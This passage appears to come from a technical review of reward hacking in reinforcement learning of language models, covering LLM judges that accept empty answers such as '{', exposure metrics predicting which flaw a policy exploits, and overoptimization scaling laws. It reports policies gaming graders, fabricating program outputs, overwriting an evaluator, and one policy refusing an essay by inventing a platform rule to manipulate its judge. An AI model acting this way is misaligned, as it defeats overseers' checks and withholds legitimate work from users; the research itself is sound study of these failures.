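Larger judges did not consistently accept fewer empty responses. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) accepted the fewest, but it was nearly useless as a judge, with a kappa of 0.10 against GPT-4o. The acceptance rate rose sharply at 1.5B to 3B, fell at 7B to 14B, and rose again at 32B and 72B. Averaged over the five test sets, the 7B model accepted 12.6% and the 72B model 66.8%. In the Llama 3 family, the 8B and 70B models were about equally bad.

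Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference. The rate at which the 72B model accepted bad answers fell from 87.6% to zero on the school problems and from 54.0% to zero on AIME. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so judges solving the question themselves can't be the whole explanation.

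The AIME results also fit the theory poorly. With the question in the prompt, the 72B model accepted "Solution" for 90.9% of AIME problems, and it very probably couldn't solve that many while writing only a yes or no. A looser version of the theory is more plausible, in which the judge may be checking whether the reference looks like a reasonable answer to the question without solving it.

The team also asked four judges to reason in writing before giving a verdict, sampled five verdicts, and took the majority. This reduced the 72B model's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7B model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. On the school problems, the 7B model's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Both Llama models improved on most test sets. The team didn't test reasoning and voting separately, so it is unclear which of them raised the 7B model's rates.

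Voting can only remove errors that vary between samples. If a judge accepts an empty response with a probability of 0.2 on each try, a majority of five independent verdicts accepts it about 6% of the time. If the probability is 0.8, the majority accepts it 94% of the time, so voting increases errors on bad responses that the judge accepts more than half the time.

### Newer judges

Some newer graders accept these patterns much less often. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested 14 patterns on 471 mathematics problems. The patterns included a lone "{", random characters, a false claim that the answer is correct, and text posing as a system message. xVerify, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters trained to compare answers with references, accepted each pattern on at most two of the 471 problems (0.4%).

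Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model from 2026, marked "{" correct for 84.7% of the problems, despite instructions to reject nonsensical answers. It rarely accepted the other patterns, with rates of 3.2% for "Thought process:" and 0.6% for the fake system message. Qwen3.8-27B, from the same year, accepted "Thought process:" most often, for 1.5% of the problems.

This is real progress, but an average over patterns can mislead, because a policy needs only one pattern it can exploit. Qwen3.6 accepted one of the 14 patterns on 84.7% of problems. That alone averages out to about 6% across all 14, which is close to o1's figure in the earlier test.

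Accuracy on ordinary answers was again a poor predictor of how often a judge accepted bad ones. Lyu and colleagues tested six of the judges on the policy's own responses, half of which were correct, and all six scored between 93% and 99%. One of them, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier built on a DeepSeek model, scored 97.9% but accepted "{" as the answer to 63% of the problems. The model it was built on scored 93.3% and accepted "{" for only 13%, so training the verifier to grade better had apparently also made it easier to fool.

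The audits also found different error rates for the same judge. Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" for 86% of the problems in this audit, compared with 24.2% of the MATH problems in the earlier one. The audits used different problems, but the difference in prompts probably mattered more. Zhao and colleagues required a bare yes or no, while Lyu and colleagues let the judge write before giving its verdict. In the earlier tests, adding written reasoning and voting had raised the rate on MATH to 58.0%. A published error rate therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt has to measure the rate again.

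If a judge rejects a pattern on all 471 problems in the audit, it could still accept that pattern up to about 0.6% of the time, at 95% confidence. The audit also covers only patterns that researchers already know. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Li, Wu and Liu, who used a judge's next-token predictions to search for tokens that would flip its verdict. These tokens raised false-positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. With more realistic additions to a response, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

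### Errors that judges share

Because one judge can be wrong, a developer might take a majority vote of several. If nine judges each accept 10% of bad answers and their errors are independent, the majority accepts only about one in 1,100 bad answers. If all nine make the same mistakes, the majority still accepts 10%.

Real judges seem to be closer to the second case than one would hope. In a study by Kohli that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine frontier models carried about as much information as two independent votes. A standard formula shows how much overlap this implies. If every pair of $n$ judges has errors with correlation $\rho$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

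$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges are worth two independent votes when the correlation between them, $\rho$, is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3 votes, so adding more is mostly a waste of money.

In the tests with empty responses, models from Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all accepted the same few words as correct answers, though at very different rates. These companies train on overlapping text, in which a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step" usually comes before a solution. That may be why the phrase influences all of their models, but no experiment has tested this.

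Shared errors also make problems harder to notice. A developer may use a second judge to check whether the policy is really improving. If the second judge makes the same mistakes as the first, both scores rise as the policy learns to exploit them. Rules, tests and human readers are more likely to reveal the problem because their mistakes are less likely to coincide with the first judge's.

Errors can also cluster within a group of responses to one question. Xin found that the failures of a rule for grading mathematics answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.53 across eight attempts, where 1 would mean that all eight attempts at a question had the same outcome. Gupta and Joshi caution that the difficulty of the question, which all the attempts share, may explain part of this correlation. Such clustering is less harmful for GRPO than it looks, because a group in which the rule rejects every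 response produces no update rather than a wrong one.

### Rates that change during training

Nearly all of these rates come from fixed collections of responses, while the responses that a grader sees in training keep changing.

Gupta and Joshi report a result from Zhou and colleagues, who studied a judge that works without reference answers. As the models writing the responses got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 32% to 83%, probably because a strong model's wrong answers contain fewer visible mistakes. The judge also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

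Suppose a policy improves from 10% to 70% correct, and the judge accepts 90% of its good answers throughout. If the judge's false-positive rate stays at 32%, the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 76% to 13%. If the rate instead rises to 83% as the policy improves, that share falls only to 28%, and J drops from 0.58 to 0.07, which means the judge can barely tell good answers from bad by the time most of the policy's answers are correct.

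This calculation is hypothetical because Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than following one policy through training. A judge with a reference answer should also be less vulnerable, since it can reject a convincing argument that ends in the wrong number. Gupta and Joshi treat drift in such judges as a hypothesis. Drift is also not inevitable. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi also survey, a policy trained on unit tests with known gaps, and the tests did not accept more wrong programs over 800 steps of training.

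Still, the collapsed run by Zhao and colleagues shows that an early measurement can fail completely even when the judge has the reference. The team measured the kappa of 0.88 on responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a close relative of the policy that collapsed, and the judge was reliable on responses like those. By the end of training, the policy produced almost no such responses, and the unchanged judge accepted about nine in ten of the responses it did produce.

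Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. Two measurements are probably too few for a long run, because the policy can collapse between them and waste the remaining computation. Reading a small random sample of accepted responses at regular intervals would take little time. It can miss rare or subtle errors, but it would have caught a policy that answered nearly every question with "Thought Process:".

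## How a policy learns to exploit a false positive

A judge that accepts a lone "{" as a correct answer does no harm until the policy outputs one. This occasionally happens because the policy picks each token partly at random, and GRPO can then reinforce that output until the policy produces it regularly.

Suppose each training step draws eight responses to each of 32 questions, and 1% of the policy's responses contain only "{". That makes two or three per step. If the judge accepts "{" 63% of the time, one or two of them get a reward of 1. On a hard question, the other seven responses in the group are probably wrong, and the judge rejects them. The accepted "{" then gets a large positive advantage, and the other seven get small negative ones.

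The update makes "{" more likely on other questions too. Because "{" is the same token everywhere, rewards from different questions all strengthen the same choice, whereas a correct solution depends on hundreds of tokens that suit one problem. The next batch contains slightly more of these responses, which receive slightly more rewards.

This kind of growth is easy to miss at first. If the share rose by 5% of its current value at every step, it would go from 1% to 7% in the first 40 steps and to nearly 50% in the next 40. Meanwhile the average reward would rise, as it does when training goes well.

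Once the pattern fills nearly every group, little can reverse it. If the judge accepts all eight copies, their rewards are equal and the group produces no update. If it rejects some, training can favor a correct answer, but only if the policy still writes one. A small KL penalty did not prevent the collapse into "Thought Process:".

### Why hard questions matter

The size of the push depends on how many other responses the judge accepts. For a group of eight in which it accepts a share $q$, Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of each accepted response as

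$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts only one of the eight responses, that response gets an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts six, each gets 0.54. (The formula divides the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight, so 2.47 is a little lower than the 2.65 from the earlier formula.) A false positive therefore pushes the policy more than four times as hard when it is the only success in its group as when it is one of six. Normalization helps the policy learn from a rare correct answer to a hard question, but it magnifies a rare false positive in the same way.

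The judge also rejects the pattern some of the time, and those rejections count against it. Averaged over both outcomes, the pattern's advantage in a large group is about

$$\frac{\mathrm{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. So a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average response.

In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the vulnerable judges accepted roughly 21% of early responses to hard questions and 64% of those to easy ones. At these rates, a pattern that the judge accepts 63% of the time has an average advantage of +1.03 on hard questions and −0.02 on easy ones, so on easy questions the policy gets no more reward for writing "{" than for trying to solve the problem. A pattern accepted 90% of the time still averages +0.54 on easy questions, so easy questions probably slow the exploitation of the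 worst flaws but may not prevent it.

### A more accurate verifier that a policy hacked

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran into this problem while trying to fix rules that reject many correct mathematical answers. They had a small language model regrade every answer that a rule had rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and measured its average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The best checkpoint trained with the rule alone scored 55.0%, compared with 57.3% when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an ordinary reasoning model, regraded the rejected answers.

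The team then fine-tuned the small model to check answers, using about 20,000 of its own responses whose verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's. Among answers the rule had rejected, the tuned verifier accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

It was still a worse training signal. After about 450 steps, its rewards rose sharply, while those from GPT-4o, which the team used as a check, then fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long strings of gibberish. The best checkpoint scored 55.6%, barely better than training with the rule alone, and accuracy later collapsed.

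The verifier wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. In one logged case, the problem was to compute 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the policy answered "{". The verifier misread the brace as the set {0.3}, wrote that a one-element set is equivalent to its element, and accepted the answer.

The same thing happened with general science questions, where the verifier's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's after about 200 steps. The policy scored 36.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, before training. It scored 35.9% after training with the verifier, compared with 41.4% after training with the rule.

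Fine-tuning may not fully explain why the tuned verifier was easier to fool than the original model. Huang and colleagues included the question in the tuned verifier's prompt but not in the original model's. When Zhao and colleagues tested judges with empty responses, leaving the question out made one judge much harder to fool. The comparison between the two graders therefore mixes the effects of fine-tuning and the prompt.

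#### A verifier that gives only a verdict

Huang and colleagues had better results with xVerify-3B-Ia, a discriminative verifier, which returns a verdict without reasoning first. Its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's through step 550, and the policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems was still rising at the end. The team suggests that discriminative verifiers are safer because they write no reasoning that a strange answer could derail.

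The output format can't be enough by itself, since the judge in the "Thought Process:" collapse also answered only yes or no. xVerify's training on correct and incorrect answers may matter more, but a single run can't separate the two effects. xVerify was also more accurate than the tuned verifier on the answers that the rule had rejected. The results show only that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a policy will hack a judge, not that accuracy makes a judge easier to hack.

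It is harder to explain why the policy never hacked the original small model, which accepted answers made of empty symbols 23.6% of the time, not far below the tuned verifier's 29.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the flaw, but this is hard to believe because the exploit consists of typing one character.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

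Lyu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. A pattern earns a reward only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates to get what they call the pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat{p}\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, and $\hat{p}$ is the pattern's propensity, the share of the starting policy's responses that show it. The "{" in the opening example has an exposure of 256 × 0.01 × 0.63, or about 1.6 rewarded responses per step.

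Averaging over several symbols also hid most of the difference between the two judges in Huang's experiment. In the audit by Lyu and colleagues, the tuned verifier accepted the symbol "{" nearly five times as often as the original model did.

#### The seeding design

The idea was hard to test because the 14 patterns in the team's audit appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses from the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. So before reinforcement learning, the team took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some of them with the patterns, and fine-tuned the policy on the result.

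Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The team divided the patterns into three groups and rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so every pattern had each share once, regardless of how often the judges accepted it. This separates propensity from the false-positive rate, since the two might otherwise be correlated. To measure the propensities, the team sampled 4,000 responses from each version on each set of questions. It recorded every exposure before training began.

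The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Four judges graded hard questions, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and, in separate runs, easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The other three judges graded only hard questions. Each of these 11 combinations of judge and difficulty was run with three versions of the policy, for a total of 33 runs, and the remaining three runs were controls without seeding. The judge was the only source of reward, and there was no KL penalty. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of test responses that fit the pattern, were wrong and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

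#### What the policies exploited

Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard questions and in none of the 12 on easy ones. In every run with exploitation, the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five, it ranked first on neither.

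Exposure also explains why Huang's policy could hack one judge and not the other. On hard questions, the policy exploited a pattern in all three runs with the tuned verifier, but in only one of the runs with the original model. That was the only one of those runs in which the highest exposure exceeded 1.92, the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern in the main runs.

The team then ran a stricter test with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs in which either the judge accepted the higher-exposure pattern less often or the policy wrote it less often. Three of the six runs went as follows.

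| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that an advanced algorithm confirmed the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
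| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | never |

Each pair of rows is one run. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern that the team had named in advance, within the range of steps the team had predicted. But the ranges were wide. For the first run in the table, the team predicted step 82, with a range from 44 to 153.

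#### After the first exploit

Exposure predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, but not which one it keeps using. In the second run in the table, "Thought process:" had replaced "{" by step 300. Once "{" filled most groups, the average acceptance rate rose toward 69%, the judge's acceptance rate for "{". Another pattern could then gain only if the judge accepted it more often than that and the policy occasionally wrote it. In all six runs across the project where a later exploit replaced an earlier one, the later pattern had the higher false-positive rate.

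The team also repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of them, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the fourth, exposure predicted a fake system notice. The judge accepted that pattern 30% of the time but was already accepting 26% of the policy's responses, so the pattern gave the policy almost no advantage. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, the policy exploited a different one, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than exploitation had begun in the original runs.

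#### How far the result reaches

The biggest limitation is that the policies exploited only patterns the team had planted. The three unseeded control runs showed no exploitation. Even if a judge had accepted all the natural patterns, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03. In the team's data, the time until exploitation appears roughly inversely proportional to exposure. If that trend held down to an exposure of 0.03, which nobody has tested, exploitation at that level would begin after about 10,000 steps.

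Large runs can reach such numbers sooner because they draw more samples. Huang's run drew 8,192 responses per step, 32 times as many. If its policy had produced the patterns at the same natural rate, it would have written about 400 of them by step 450, when the hacking began. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, exploited patterns had been rewarded 234 to 804 times before exploitation began. The estimate for Huang's run falls within that range, but this may be a coincidence, since the policies differ and each response carries less weight in a larger batch.

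Chance also affects whether a policy learns an exploit that it is unlikely to produce. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which 10 training runs on mathematics problems used the same type of judge and differed only in their random seeds. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

The 12-to-6 result also overstates exposure's advantage over the false-positive rate. The 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not 12 independent tests. A developer may also care more about which patterns a policy will exploit at all than about which it will exploit first, and the false-positive rate predicted that nearly as well. Given one pattern that a policy exploited and one that it didn't, exposure ranked the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate.

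Exposure also covers only patterns someone has thought to measure. The experiments used one small policy on problems with whole-number answers, and a larger policy could find flaws outside the 14. The hard and easy questions also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference between them.

### Why some exploits stall learning and others destroy it

Exploiting a flaw doesn't always ruin a policy. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* examined when it does, using sums of three to six decimal numbers, which a program could grade perfectly. Each run added one kind of error to the program's grades and trained a policy for 500 steps. The table gives the share of new problems each policy then solved on the first attempt. Before training, the shares were 20.6% and 16.2%.

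| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

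The Qwen policy lost 3.4 points when trained with a grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but 85 points with a grader that erred only on responses containing "python". A larger model, OLMo3-32B, showed the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse.

The two trigger words led to different behaviors. With "Certainly", the policy began its answer with the word and then usually did the arithmetic correctly. With "python", it wrote a short program for the sum and, because it couldn't run the program, made up the output. For one problem whose answer is 79.637, the made-up output was about −33.05. The grader rewarded made-up outputs as much as correct answers, so the policy lost the ability to add.

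The paper calls its measure of this difference the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y) \mid y \text{ contains } t\big]$$

Here $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that response $y$ would get from an error-free grader, and the average is over responses with the trigger. A positive average means that these responses tend to be better than the rest of their group.

The team then trained a separate policy for each of about 60 three-word phrases. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the starting policy's responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it led the policy to repeat the instructions instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2%. The phrase "let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. It disappeared during training, and the policy reached 89% accuracy. Phrases with a positive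 conditional advantage usually spread even when they were rare at the start, and accuracy levelled off too low, at 68% for "to the result".

The rare bad phrase disappeared even though the grader accepted every response that contained it. Correct responses probably displaced it because they earned the same reward and were more common at the start.

#### Triggers that work only some of the time

When the grader accepted "python" responses only half the time, the policy didn't exploit the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect grader. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that is too low. But conditional advantage is calculated from the true reward, so it doesn't depend on how often the grader accepts "python" responses.

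The comparison with the group average explains this better. At the start, the policy gets about 20% of the sums right, so a trigger that works half the time earns more reward than doing the arithmetic. That advantage disappears once the policy gets more than half the sums right, while a trigger that always works keeps its advantage. When the grader accepted "python" 80% of the time, the result was in between. The Qwen policy's accuracy first fell toward collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps.

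A trigger also has no effect on training if the policy never writes it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced the word "python" on these problems, and it learned as it would have with a perfect grader.

#### Lower error rates with worse results

A grader with a lower overall error rate at the start of training can do more damage than one with a higher rate. In one experiment, the grader accepted answers close to the correct value, whether too high or too low. In another, it accepted close answers on only one side of the correct value, which halved the range of accepted wrong answers. The one-sided grader did more damage, probably because it taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

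Systematic false negatives did much less harm than false positives because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every response in English, which at first included nearly all of the correct ones. The Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repeated English words that confused the program detecting the language. Both policies then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

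### Leaky tests that did little measurable harm

In all these cases, a single trigger works on many questions. Unit tests for code, by contrast, usually have flaws that let a particular wrong program pass on one task but not on others.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether this matters in a preregistered experiment, with the main hypotheses and analysis fixed before the data existed. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds. One group of policies earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang also used the larger set to grade both groups on 292 held-out tasks.

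Policies trained with the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward during training but did almost as well on the held-out tasks. They trailed by 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75 at 95% confidence, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Among the programs that passed the original tests, the share that failed the larger set rose only from 14.5% to 15.2% during training.

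The extra reward mostly reflected mistakes the policy was already making, since the untrained model produced the same wrong outputs on most of the tasks that Zhang checked. Only about 48% of the apparent false positives turned out on inspection to be wrong programs. The rest included correct programs that faulty tests in the larger set had rejected.

GRPO sometimes reinforced wrong programs. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so only wrong programs got a positive advantage. But a bug that passes one task's tests is of little use on the next task. In groups with both right and wrong accepted programs, GRPO gave both kinds the same advantage, so it didn't push the policy from one toward the other.

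This result offers limited reassurance. Both sets of policies improved by less than 3 points on the held-out tasks, so the choice of tests could have made only a small difference. A gap of 0.75 points would be a quarter or more of that improvement. The models also had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable policy might find a trick that works on every task.

Such tricks exist when the policy can access the grader. Gupta and Joshi list an experiment by Wu and Tang in which the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. One policy eventually overwrote it in 99.9% of its responses and solved 1.2% of the problems. Both experiments graded code by running it, but overwriting the evaluator works on any task.

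### The conditions that have to hold together

A false positive leads to hacking only if the policy produces its trigger often enough for the run to reinforce it, the grader accepts the trigger more often than the policy's other responses, and the same trigger works across many questions. For example, a judge that accepts "{" every time does no harm if the policy never writes it. Similarly, frequent bugs in code may never turn into a general habit.

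Even when all three conditions hold, the damage depends on whether the trigger replaces the solution. A policy that adds "Certainly" to a correct solution can stop improving, while one that writes only "{" no longer solves the problem.

These conditions can also change during a run. As the policy solves more of its questions, the grader accepts more of its ordinary responses, and a trigger that works only some of the time loses its advantage over them. If the developer then replaces the solved questions with harder ones to keep the groups informative, the average acceptance rate falls and the trigger can regain that advantage.

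## Hacking where there is no answer key

When a judge accepts "{" as the answer to a mathematics problem, anyone who reads the response can see the error. Errors are harder to spot when a judge scores an essay or medical advice, because there is no answer key. If a judge gives an essay 8 out of 10 and a careful reader would give it 7, neither score is clearly a mistake. But if the judge adds that extra point whenever an essay is longer, more flattering or more heavily formatted, training moves the policy a little further toward those traits at every step.

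Reward hacking can begin as real improvement. When a policy's answers are too short, longer ones are better, and a reward model trained on those answers correctly learns to favor length. But it keeps rewarding length after the extra words stop helping, so the training reward continues to rise after the true reward has started to fall.

### The rise and fall of true reward

To see true reward fall, researchers have to estimate it throughout training, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had already built. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized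 against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In both cases they measured how far the outputs had moved from the starting policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the quantity that a KL penalty limits. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

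$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives about 1.2 for eight responses and 5.9 for 1,000.

With either method, the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the team found that these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how strongly further optimization reduces it, with separate values for each method. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. According to the same formulas, the policy has lost its entire gain by the time the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-n, or about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

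Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve predicted the results of a later experiment up to n = 60,000 well. The reinforcement-learning curve is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

Larger reward models allowed more optimization before the true reward started to fall. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size, while $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 and raises it by about a third.

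More training data helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty made the policy stop sooner but didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence from the starting policy. The team therefore compares the penalty to ending training early, but warns that this result may depend on the settings.

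#### Why the reward falls

Noise in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. Suppose its score equals the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. When optimization raises the score by one point, the true reward rises on average by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The other half is wasted, but the true reward never goes down.

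A fall requires errors that grow as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example, and report in a footnote that they saw optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. They think larger reward models have a smaller $\beta$ because these models stay accurate on a wider range of responses.

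A weakness of the design is that the gold reward model isn't the true reward and may share errors with the smaller models, as LLM judges often do with one another. The team also expected its policies to be too weak to actively manipulate a grader, and advised caution about extending the curves to stronger policies.

### What later work changed

The fall in true reward also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy directly on preference pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits their results when GPT-4's preferences are used in place of the true reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, so the results are weak evidence for that exact formula. Correcting for length during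 training didn't prevent the fall and may have made it worse. Length is probably only one of several features that a policy can overdo.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that in a simplified model, where the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain over the starting policy can't exceed

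$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Moving further from the starting policy is useful only if the data can support it, and the supported distance grows with the logarithm of $M$. For best-of-n, this means that ten times as many comparisons justify choosing among roughly ten times as many responses.

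With $p = 1$, a 500-fold increase in data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the ceiling by only about 37%. The team tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms fit that model almost equally well. For the larger models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ had a clearer advantage.

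This result is better evidence about the height of the peak than about what comes after it. In the theory, the reward model's scores are calibrated estimates given the data, so optimizing harder against them eventually stops helping but does no harm. Aouad and colleagues also tested only best-of-n and a method that reweights a fixed pool of responses. They didn't train a policy, which can move much further from its starting point and reach responses that no pool would contain.

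### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-standard design with LLM judges. The gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, which rated responses from 0 to 9. The team fine-tuned Qwen3 models to act as judges, using about 164,000 of these ratings. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score immediately. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first wrote out their thinking, which they learned to do by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. The team then used the judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

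The policies hacked every non-reasoning judge. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and let the gold score peak higher, much as larger reward models had in 2022. But even the 14B judge didn't prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty.

The 4B and 8B reasoning judges appeared to solve the problem. The gold judge's scores for the policies trained with them rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. Responses from a Llama policy trained with the 4B judge showed why. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy refused and claimed that the platform's rules forbade writing text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, praised its own refusal as correct, and invented a rule that banned exactly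 this request. The gold judge treated the rule as genuine in its reasoning and gave the response a 9.

The policy used the same strategy in all of the roughly 100 responses the team inspected. The judge's instructions already included a warning about text designed to manipulate it, because earlier trials had produced such text. Rewording the instructions to describe this trick didn't help.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6%. Two far more capable models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, scored 92.4% and 89.2%. On the benchmark's harder prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing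 and 86.2% on the harder prompts. It wrote extra requirements into its responses, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as part of the user's request. The policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the result may depend on the starting model.

Agreement with the gold judge didn't predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14B non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4B reasoning judge 85.9. Giving the 14B judge a rubric written by the gold judge raised its agreement to 89.7, but the policies still hacked it. They also hacked reasoning judges trained only with reinforcement learning, without access to the gold judge's reasoning.

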